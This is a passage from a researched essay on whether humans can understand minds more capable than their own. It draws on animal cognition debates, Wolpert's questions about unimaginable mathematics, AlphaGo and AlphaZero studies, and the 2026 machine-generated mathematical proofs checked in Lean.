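According to *Discontinuity between human and nonhuman minds?* (2008), a post on a psychology blog, most of the researchers who commented on the paper opposed it vigorously, and several cited the abilities of dolphins and birds. The psychologist Edward Wasserman suggested in *On possible discontinuities between human and nonhuman minds* (2008) that animals might reason better about relations if they had the right experiences first. Researchers could not yet give animals those experiences, because nobody knew which early experiences lead children to reason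 this way.

Lupyan (2008), in *Taking symbols for granted?*, found the evidence that animals fail these tests convincing, but asked whether humans pass them because they have external symbol systems, such as language. Other psychologists had already claimed that a child who grew up alone on a desert island would think much like other great apes. Penn and his colleagues believe the break goes deeper than language and culture can explain. If they are wrong, our ancestors may have crossed the threshold by acquiring a tool. In that case, we could not rule out that users of another tool, as different from language as language is from a bird's alarm call, would cross a further threshold.

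*Explaining human cognitive autapomorphies* (2008) argues that the gap may also look sharp only because all the intermediate species have died out. We can't give the matching task to extinct relatives such as Neanderthals, so we can't tell from living animals alone whether our ancestors took one large step or many small ones.

Conclusive evidence for a sharp break would count against the view that minds differ only by degree. It would not rule out further breaks, just as ice melting at one temperature does not rule out water boiling at a higher one.

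### Wolpert's twelve questions

David Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, thinks that a great deal probably lies beyond us. His essay consists of twelve questions, most of which arise from the answer to the previous one.

Wolpert starts with why humans can do science at all. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have given our ancestors only as much intelligence as they needed to find food and live together on the savanna. We would expect to lack any ability that was useless there, even if a complete account of reality requires it. Yet after a long, gradual rise, human abilities seem to have jumped around 50,000 years ago. He asks why this happened, and why only to us.

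He next asks whether another species might have an equivalent of our science that we can't recognise. He thinks not, because such a species would have transformed the Earth as we have. He then considers whether whales or dolphins might have the minds for science but lack the hands, and suggests that the jump may have happened because humans had both. They could build tools that helped them think, then use those tools to build better ones.

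Wolpert's fifth question is whether this process has only enlarged the abilities we were born with or can also produce new kinds of ability. He suspects it has only enlarged them. If so, our progress from the savanna to quantum physics may be "a small divot" compared with what we will never reach.

To support this, he offers a calculation that he admits is crude. Billions of species have lived on Earth, and all those whose minds we can assess lack some ability needed to understand reality in full, because they can't understand even our science. By a rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, if something has been true in all of *n* cases, the probability that it will be true in the next is

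(*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

Given a billion species, Laplace's rule puts the chance that humans are the exception at about one in a billion, but it assumes that we know nothing else about the next case. We know a good deal about humans that sets them apart. The same calculation would give odds of a billion to one against humans being able to write, since no other species can.

The sixth question is whether we might be living in a computer simulation, and whether its makers could then answer questions that we never could. Wolpert uses this to introduce sequences of ever more powerful machines. One sequence starts with an ordinary computer. Suppose we give it an *oracle*, an imaginary device that can always determine whether an ordinary program ever stops, as the accelerating machine could. The new machine still can't determine this for every program that uses the oracle. That would take a second,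 more powerful oracle, then a third, and so on without end.

This ladder is an exact model of further thresholds that no amount of time or paper could overcome, so the idea is at least coherent. But the ladder doesn't show that any mind is higher on it than we are, because nobody knows how to build even the first oracle.

Wolpert next observes that every theorem and proof in human mathematics is a finite string of symbols from a finite alphabet, such as "1 + 1 = 2". Physics uses the same mathematics, so our whole account of nature has this form too. He then asks whether this is an accident of our history, and he thinks it is, because human language has the same form. People developed language for purposes such as talking round the fire after a hunt, and it would be remarkable if it also suited the deepest structure of the world. His ninth question is whether we have really been so lucky or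 merely can't conceive of anything that language doesn't fit.

Mathematics partly supports his suspicion. Every description is a finite string of symbols, and we can put all finite strings in one list, ordered by length and then alphabetically. We can't list all the numbers between 0 and 1, because given any list of them written as endless decimals, we can construct a number that is missing from it. This number differs from the first entry in its first digit, from the second in its second, and so on. So almost all these numbers have no description in any language.

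It's less clear that this affects our chances of understanding a superintelligence. If the superintelligence runs on ordinary computers, its memory and programs also consist of finite strings of symbols, so Wolpert's limit would apply to it as much as to us. Only a mind that worked differently could go beyond that limit, and such a mind might not be able to express what it knew in any message we could receive.

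Wolpert's tenth question is the most important for the comparison with animals. A paramecium, a single-celled pond creature, doesn't know the answers to our questions or even that questions exist. Wolpert asks whether our minds might lack something equally basic. He goes further than Dennett's remark about monkeys and electrons by suggesting that asking questions may be a poor way to learn about the world, and that better minds might do something else.

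In the eleventh, Wolpert tries to imagine the alternatives. A proof might have infinitely many steps, or each of its sentences might contain infinitely many symbols. It might also be spread out in several dimensions instead of forming a sequence. Mathematicians have studied some systems of this kind, but they reason about them in ordinary finite sentences. Wolpert thinks we can refer to such mathematics without really conceiving of it, much as we could use the word "fleem" for a superintelligence's goal.

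### Asking our successors

Wolpert sees several ways we could find out whether something is beyond us. We might build a machine that can do what no ordinary computer can, or enhance our own brains enough to detect what we are missing. We might learn to talk to whales, or to an extraterrestrial civilisation, and ask them. He thinks we will most likely create more capable successors within 50 to 100 years, either by redesigning living things or by building AI systems. He presumes that we will go extinct soon after they arrive, and suggests asking them before then.

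If they answered yes, we would be taking their word for it, so a demonstration would be better. Wolpert points out that some of what we now call random or arbitrary, such as the constants of nature, might make sense to a better mind. A successor could write down the next ten digits of such a constant before anybody had measured them. If it did this repeatedly, we would know it had found an explanation we had missed. We would still have to try to learn the explanation, since it might be new to us but not beyond our understanding.

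Wolpert gives another reason to think that AI systems will soon be beyond our understanding. They may make agreements with one another in the form of computer programs, which can be as complicated as any other program, so no human could work out in general what would happen. He compares this to the flash crash of 2010, when simple trading programs helped to take 1,000 points off the Dow Jones within minutes. The crash is a good example of people failing to follow how machines interact. But no computer can work out in general what arbitrary programs will do, so the AI systems couldn't predict every outcome of their own agreements either, and this limit doesn't separate their minds from ours.

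### A threshold just below ourselves

Perhaps any mind would believe it had already passed the last threshold. Wolpert imagines a cynic who hears that language and mathematics can describe all of reality and says how lucky humans are. An ant that could describe the world only in scent trails might also think it lucky that scent trails were enough, and a plant that turned towards the sun might think the same about turning.

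If every mind would claim to have passed the last threshold, whether or not it had, then the fact that we claim it is no evidence either way. We have to judge the claim by the reasons people give for it.

People have moved such lines in their own favour before. Many considered mastery of chess a high point of human intellect until machines achieved it, and then decided that it proved little. But people who looked for a threshold in computation did not draw it just below themselves, since Rule 110, the row of black and white cells, is also above it. The further claim that people can *learn* anything, which nobody has defined as precisely as universality, deserves more suspicion.

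### Thinking without human limits

Wolpert's unimaginable mathematics would require minds that don't work with finite strings of symbols. In *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020), the psychologist Thomas Griffiths gives a reason why even ordinary computers might think in ways we find hard to follow. He argues that three limits shape human intelligence: we live for only a few decades, we have one brain's worth of computing power, and we can share our thoughts only slowly, through language and gestures.

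We have to learn from a few examples because we have so little time, and we break big problems into small ones because we have so little computing power. We pass on knowledge through teaching and culture because we can't copy the contents of one brain into another. Mo Putera, who summarised the paper in an online comment, concluded that a mind with more computing power might find solutions that are better than ours but incomprehensible to us.

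Griffiths's example is Rubik's cube. People solve it in stages, for instance by completing one layer and then the next, and usually take about 50 moves. A computer with a table of the best move for every position never needs more than 20. Because the short solution has no stages, somebody watching it might see no sign of progress until the last few turns. A person can learn the 50-move method in a weekend and explain what each part is for.

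Humans may not be able to understand everything by taking it in small enough steps. If people divide problems up because their brains are small, a mind with a much larger brain might not need to, and its thoughts might not divide into parts we could follow. Human knowledge also comes in a form that people can teach, because otherwise it would die with whoever discovered it. Machines that could copy what they had learned directly into one another would not need to make it teachable.

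But the cube doesn't show that the computer understands something we don't. If the only reason for the ninth move is that it leads to a solution in eleven more, the computer understands the move no better than we do, and neither would a superintelligence that read the table. The example would support a further threshold only if the table contained a pattern that some other mind could grasp and we could not.

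No real mind can have unlimited computing power. Suppose a problem offers thirty choices at every step. A mind that could examine a million times as many possibilities as we can would see only about four steps further ahead, because 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 is 810,000. It would soon have to break hard problems into parts, as we do. Its parts might be far bigger than ours, though, and we would have to hope we could break them down further.

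### Strange intelligence

The argument so far has treated minds as above or below our own. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (February 2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject that way of comparing minds. They define intelligence as the ability to use information to achieve goals in some environment. The more kinds of goals and environments a mind can cope with, the more general its intelligence. There are vast numbers of both, and no correct way to weigh them against one another. Someone could invent a formula that gave a machine a score of 3.56, but an equally sensible formula could give it a very different score.

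Chilson and Schwitzgebel call minds that think as we do *familiar* and minds that don't *strange*. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, but even an octopus needs to move about, find food and mate, as we do. AI systems need none of these things, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider them the strangest minds we have met. They expect these systems to far exceed humans at some tasks and fail at others that most people find easy, even when the tasks look similar to us.

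Researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that nobody sees a difference, yet a program that had labelled it correctly gets it wrong. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues found that the programs were responding consistently to features that are in the pictures but that people can't see. Critics had taken the mistakes as proof that such programs understand nothing, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare them to optical illusions, which fool people without proving that people are stupid.

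On this view, being advanced and being incomprehensible are separate things. We find it hard to work out what an octopus wants, but few people would take that as a sign that it is more advanced than we are. A machine much less capable than us might be just as baffling if its mind were as unlike ours, while a far more capable one might be quite easy to follow if it thought along human lines.

The psychologist Steven Pinker also thinks it is a mistake to extend a single scale beyond humans. In an exchange that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, Pinker defends IQ as a measure of differences between people, but compares it to a magazine's overall rating of a car. Cars with better engines may tend to have better sound systems, he argues, but the rating doesn't explain how engines work, and nobody could design a supercar by imagining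 a higher score. Aaronson replies that we could recognise a mind that was to the mathematician John von Neumann as von Neumann was to an average person. He sees no reason why human brains should be near the limit of what is possible, since they had to fit through the birth canal and run on very little energy.

Aaronson's reply doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, because we can compare a machine with the best humans one field at a time. If two minds differed at random in ten independent abilities, the chance that one would be better at all ten would be 1 in 512. But engineers don't build machines at random, and they can work on the weaknesses they find. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect people to keep some advantages as long as machines are built differently from us. That is a reasonable guess about what engineers will achieve, but it doesn't follow from the fact that intelligence has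 many dimensions.

They also write that there is no sharp break between narrow and general intelligence. Even if they are right, an ability that varies by degree can still change abruptly at one point. FlooP, which is BlooP with one restriction removed, can compute much more than BlooP, and its abilities are no less varied. The many dimensions of intelligence make it unlikely that a single threshold separates minds that can understand everything from those that can't, but there could still be thresholds for particular subjects.

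### Subjects with and without a ceiling

Some subjects have a ceiling that no mind can exceed. For example, a person who plays noughts and crosses well can always draw, even against a superintelligence. Most subjects have no such obvious limit, so it may be a mistake to ask whether humans have passed the last threshold in every subject at once.

Human understanding sometimes limits how complex a superintelligence's work can usefully be. If people asked it to design a city, they would need to be able to find their way to the station and back to their own front doors. A city that nobody could find their way around would be a bad one, however ingenious its design. Residents might still find it impossible to follow the designer's reasons for putting a particular street where it did.

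A superintelligence that composed music for itself would be free of that constraint. Its music might sound like static to us, but we could test it for structure by having other machines, built separately, predict the next second of the recording. If they did much better than chance, the music would have a structure, even if no human ever noticed it.

Whether performance in a subject has a ceiling doesn't determine whether people can understand it. Any position of a Rubik's cube can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, but the shortest solutions are harder to follow than ordinary ones. Gödel proved that no consistent list of axioms we could write down would settle every question about whole numbers, so mathematicians will never run out of things to discover, but people can still learn a great deal of mathematics.

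The answer may differ between physics, mathematics and the arrangements that advanced minds make among themselves. If nature has only a few basic laws, people might one day know them all, and a superintelligence would have no others to discover. It could still apply those laws to things far too complicated for us to understand. For example, it might design a treatment for ageing that depended on thousands of small effects in the body over forty years. Doctors could test whether the treatment worked without being able to say why, as they already do with some drugs.

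## What people have understood of machines that outperform them

In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol at Go. Like those doctors, Go players could see that its moves worked but couldn't always say why. People have since studied several machines that outperform them. None is a superintelligence, but they are the nearest thing we have to a test of what a weaker mind can learn about a stronger one.

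### Move 37 and professional Go

On the 37th move of its second game against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo put a stone on the fifth line from the edge of the board, where professionals would normally have chosen the third or fourth. The move surprised Lee and the commentators. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) note in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that people still discuss it as an example of superhuman knowledge. Everybody knew the move was meant to help AlphaGo win, because its makers had trained it to win at Go, but they didn't know how the move would help.

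It takes more than a single surprising move to show whether people can learn from such a machine. *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined how professional Go players played afterwards. It analysed more than 5.8 million moves from professional games played between 1950 and 2021, using the first sixty moves of each game. For each position, KataGo, a program stronger than any human, chose its own move and estimated the player's chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The professional's score was 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gave a 54% chance of winning and the professional's gave 51%, the professional scored 97.

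The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then began to rise in 2016 and 2017, after AlphaGo had beaten Lee and as other strong programs were appearing. Players also started to leave familiar sequences earlier in the game. Before then, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game, the move that began a sequence nobody had played before scored about 0.61 points lower than other moves. Afterwards the gap was only about 0.09 points, because these moves had improved by 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6.

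Shin and colleagues tested in several ways whether the professionals had simply memorised the programs' moves. About 60% of the human moves differed from KataGo's choice, and these improved too. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a new sequence, so nobody could have memorised the best reply, but moves 21 to 50 also got better. Replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's preferred line improved as well. Memory may explain some of the improvement, but not all of it.

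The players therefore seem to have learned some of the "how" in a form they could apply to new positions. The scores don't show whether they could have explained it. KataGo also did the scoring, so a player who had merely picked up the style of such programs would have scored higher too. But the programs beat everybody, so learning their style is still an improvement. Lee said, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more."

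### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

The Go professionals had to learn mostly from the programs' moves. Schut and colleagues looked for ideas inside AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games.

When AlphaZero considers a position, its network turns the board into long lists of numbers. One of the lists that the researchers studied has 16,384 entries. AlphaZero also searches through possible continuations and settles on one. The researchers compared the numbers along the line it chose with the numbers along lines it had considered and rejected. They looked for a list of weights *v*, most of them zero, such that at every step *t*

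*v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>t</sub><sup>−</sup>.

Here *z*<sup>+</sup> stands for the numbers along the chosen line and *z*<sup>−</sup> for those along a rejected one. The dot means multiplying each number by its weight and adding the results. Suppose each line had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) for the chosen line and (2, 1, 4) for the rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) would give 5 for the first and 1 for the second, which suggests that the second number tracks something AlphaZero chose moves to bring about. If the same weights satisfied the inequality for a whole series of moves, the researchers treated them as a candidate concept. They reversed the inequality to find things AlphaZero chose moves to avoid.

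Many candidate concepts were already known to humans or applied only to a single position. The researchers therefore tried to teach each one to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, training it on positions that exemplified the concept and then testing it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers then dropped 27.1% of the rest because patterns from human games described them too well for them to count as new, which left about 17 of every thousand original candidates.

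Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They tried four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's solutions with no explanation or name for the idea, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing its solutions and 24 of 51 after. One player went from 0 of 12 to 5 of 12, while the player with the best initial score went only from 6 of 16 to 7 of 15. The four players did better on eight of the 13 concepts, no better on three and worse on two.

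In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first moves it further up the board, lets Black chase it away by advancing a pawn, and then retreats to the square the grandmaster chose. This apparent waste of time exposes Black's king by drawing the pawn forward. A few moves later, AlphaZero gives up its queen for a knight and a bishop, which is nine points for six by the usual count. White stands better after the exchange, but would be losing if the pawn had not advanced.

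A chess player can follow this explanation of how the plan works and why the pawn's move helped AlphaZero. The reasons are easy to check because they all concern how to win.

The concept behind the plan is harder to explain. AlphaZero's weights grouped this puzzle with another, in which a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice beside White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that it isn't clear exactly what the two have in common. The grandmaster who studied the concept called the second plan useful but "not natural", and went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. The grandmaster had apparently begun to use the concept even though nobody could state it.

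The evidence for this is weak. The four grandmasters solved only eleven more puzzles between them, and some puzzles may have been easier than others. They may also have just learned to expect strange moves, which would have helped with any of AlphaZero's concepts. Comparing them with grandmasters who had studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would help to settle this.

The result of eight out of 13 also doesn't measure what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn, because people were shown only concepts that a weaker program had already learned. The discarded candidates may have included good ideas that were too complicated for that program. The lack of improvement on the other five concepts doesn't show that the grandmasters couldn't learn them, since they had only four worked examples of each.

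*Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that the system's network contained many human chess concepts, although it had learned without human games. This suggests that some concepts come from chess itself rather than from human minds in particular. However, the researchers could test only for concepts they already had, so we can infer little from their results about how many others the network contained.

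### What a machine-checked proof establishes

The proofs that machines produced in 2026 were often far longer than a chess plan, which a grandmaster can play through in minutes. On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They formed 372 groups of related results, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems, and each result took an average of about three hours of computing at the level of its ChatGPT Pro service. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%. It puts the share with a complete proof in Lean at 42%.

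Lean is a program that checks proofs. Somebody, or some machine, writes out the definitions, the claim and every step in an exact language, and Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule. Take the claim that the sum of two even numbers is even. If *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, then

*m* + *n* = 2*a* + 2*b* = 2(*a* + *b*),

which is twice a whole number. A person accepts this at a glance, but Lean needs the rule that allows the 2 to move outside the brackets. This is tedious for people. The advantage is that Lean checks the millionth step as carefully as the first.

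Lean checks only the claim it receives, which may not be the one people care about. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, and nobody had a proof for centuries. If somebody typed "odd numbers" instead of "primes", Lean would accept a one-line proof, because every such number is 1 plus an odd number. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal claims matched the original problems. By then three proofs had been withdrawn and 14 others had needed repairs, though they consider repairs normal at this level of mathematics.

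The Lean proof may also differ from the one in the accompanying paper. On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen, of the University of Cambridge, compared the Lean proof with the paper's and found that they did not correspond. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians who worked through the paper to learn why the Lean proof succeeded may therefore have been studying a different argument.

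If the formal claim is the right one, a Lean check lets people be very confident of the "what". Unlike an interactive proof, it also leaves a permanent record that anyone can recheck. The record contains every step of the "how", as Egan's very large notebook did, but a person could read any line without seeing what it was for.

OpenAI announced on 26 October that its model had proved part of another famous problem, about Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces. The proof was meant to put the theory on a firm mathematical footing. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that a committee of five outside physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied. The code is about a million lines long and would take nearly a year to read at ten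 seconds a line, eight hours a day. The committee wrote of the 1,147-page version in ordinary language that "we do not claim to fully understand" it.

### Accepting a proof and understanding it

Dongryul Kim, a number theorist in London, discovered in October that one of OpenAI's proofs had simplified his research. The proof concerned a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the great unsolved problems. Vedomosti's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that Kim was glad to have the problem solved but didn't know whether anybody understood the proof yet. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), another summary of the article, adds that the proof still had not passed verification. If it passes, Kim will be able to use the theorem even if nobody understands the proof.

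His supervisor, Ana Caraiani, told the newspaper that mathematicians need to know both that a result is true and why. As with the two graphs, the "why" here concerns the mathematics rather than the model's motives, which are fairly clear because OpenAI gave it the problems.

Some of the papers may be hard to understand simply because they are badly written. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague looked up one of his favourite problems and found the paper unintelligible. He said that if he had received it as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin". Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics* reports that other researchers found explanations that made no sense.

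A bad paper leaves out what the reader needs, so failing to understand it doesn't show that its subject is beyond the reader. The failure is closer to missing evidence than to closure. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promises better exposition in future releases and says it plans to fund workshops on understanding the main results. If experts can follow the improved versions, the writing was the problem. If they still can't after years of work with the machine's help, there will be a stronger case for a deeper obstacle, though a resource limit would still be the more likely explanation.

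Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in all 372 groups could do all sorts of new things with them. He gives this as a reason to keep human understanding at the centre of the field, and also mentions the alternative of leaving the understanding and the applications to machines too.

People may be able to understand these proofs. The Yang–Mills proof builds on methods that Tadeusz Balaban, of Rutgers University, developed in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint he believed ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the work by the 1990s. If he is right, the field was short of suitable mathematicians rather than concepts. Witten guesses that the other half of the problem, which has no such groundwork, is still far from solved.

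In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he had used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. On 28 November, Vedomosti reported that the Lean proof was still being assessed, though some members of the Lean community were fully confident in it, while 72news.ru reported that researchers had already verified it. Caraiani called the proof in many ways a victory for human mathematics, because it relied on structures that people had built. Alpöge said it was strange that answers now often come before explanations.

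Answers without explanations are still worth having. Marcus du Sautoy, a British mathematician, said that AI had helped him settle a conjecture he had worked on for 40 years, and that without that help he would probably have died not knowing the answer. But in an open letter in September, winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, warned that ideas conceived by AI would never fully come to life without trained mathematicians to develop them and pass them on.

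Their warning is partly about time. If an expert needed a month to understand each of the 372 groups of results, one person would need 31 years, but 372 experts could share the work and finish in a month. They would still fall behind if the machines produced another 372 the following week. The mathematician Timothy Gowers thinks that AI systems went from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a leading researcher within this year, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*. If machines keep improving at anything like that rate, the share of known mathematics that somebody understands could fall steadily, even if people were capable of understanding every proof. Hanson suspected in 1998 that timing was the main issue, and for mathematics he may have been right.

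A record of how the model worked might save some of that time. OpenAI released such records for only ten of the results, and Leech and colleagues object to its calling them "reasoning traces", because they are compressed summaries. Even a model's full written reasoning does not always show how it reached its answer. That matters little for a proof, which people can judge without knowing how it was found, but it would matter much more if they were trying to work out what a machine wanted, because they might have little other evidence.

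### Is there something to understand?

People may one day understand these machines better by studying intelligence itself rather than individual moves or proofs. In *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) argue that a mature science of intelligence is within human reach, although engineers now "grow" AI systems without understanding them. The essay accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they are not complacent about advanced machines.

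Biologists and philosophers once believed that chemistry and physics could never explain life, and the eminent physicist Lord Kelvin was still appealing to a "vital principle" in 1903. Claims that something can never be explained have a terrible record. But that record, like Dennett's point about monkeys and electrons, covers only mysteries that people have noticed.

The main argument that intelligence can be understood is that it repeats. Thousands of years ago, someone might have guessed that fire was understandable because it burned in many places and in similar ways each time. A thing that keeps happening usually has a common cause, unlike last week's winning lottery numbers. Intelligence also keeps working on new problems. Brains that evolved to chip handaxes went on to invent farming and nuclear reactors without first evolving a special part for reactors, so there must be some general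 pattern that those brains exploit.

This is a good reason to believe the pattern exists, but a weaker reason to believe humans can grasp it. Employment is extremely regular too, but dogs don't grasp it. For the argument to work, we must also have the right concepts or be able to form them.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people have already made progress. Statisticians and computer scientists can say precisely what makes one hypothesis simpler than another, and how strongly a piece of evidence supports a hypothesis. By some exact measures, "My neighbour is a witch; she did it" is no simpler than the equations of electricity, even though it sounds simpler. People also completely understand at least one machine that outplayed the best human chess player, Deep Blue. Programmers wrote its code by hand, so they can look up what any piece does and how it contributes to the whole.

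If a chess program counts as a mind, Deep Blue is a counterexample to Leitl's view that only its peers can understand a superior mind. Its programmers knew its goal and its method, but they could not have beaten Kasparov themselves.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that there may be no short and complete description of how ChatGPT works. The machinery behind one kind of behaviour might be spread over a thousand places in the network, more because of accidents of training than because of any principle. They think scientists might still find it hard to understand after decades of study.

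They compare this to a burning log. Nobody may ever be able to predict which splinter will become the first ember to drift west, but people know what fire is, why it happens and how to make it. Similarly, a science of intelligence could succeed without explaining every detail of every mind.

Whether a general theory would be enough depends on which details matter to us. Conitzer's ants might have had an excellent general theory of planning and still not have foreseen the anteater farms. With a superintelligence, a single detail could be what we most needed to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably agree, since they want people to work out the science before building the machine.

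### Human games and human mathematics

The Go, chess and mathematics cases were all unusually favourable to human understanding. DeepMind trained AlphaGo partly on human games. AlphaZero learned without them, but it still played chess, a human game whose rules a child can learn in an afternoon. Grandmasters could see all its pieces and would recognise any way it won. The mathematical proofs used definitions and structures that people had developed over centuries. In all these cases, the machines worked at levels of reality for which humans already had most of the concepts, whereas squid lack the concepts needed to understand research grants.

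People also had a way to tell whether the machine had succeeded, even when they didn't understand how. A game of Go has a winner, and the proof checker Lean either accepts a proof or rejects it. There is no such test for a new kind of institution, or for a life organised around an experience unknown to humans.

These cases provide the least evidence about whether people could understand why a more advanced mind acts as it does, because in every case people had chosen the machine's goal beforehand. The grandmasters worked out why AlphaZero moved a pawn because they already knew that its goal was to win. They would not have that starting point with a mind that had set its own goals.

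The evidence applies most directly to the next machines, which people will probably also build and train on human material. We can expect to keep learning some of their methods, perhaps many years after the machines have used them. We can infer much less from the evidence about minds that those machines might design, or minds that developed elsewhere. Even in chess, which has six kinds of piece and a goal everybody knew, AlphaZero used ideas that a world champion could not learn from four examples.
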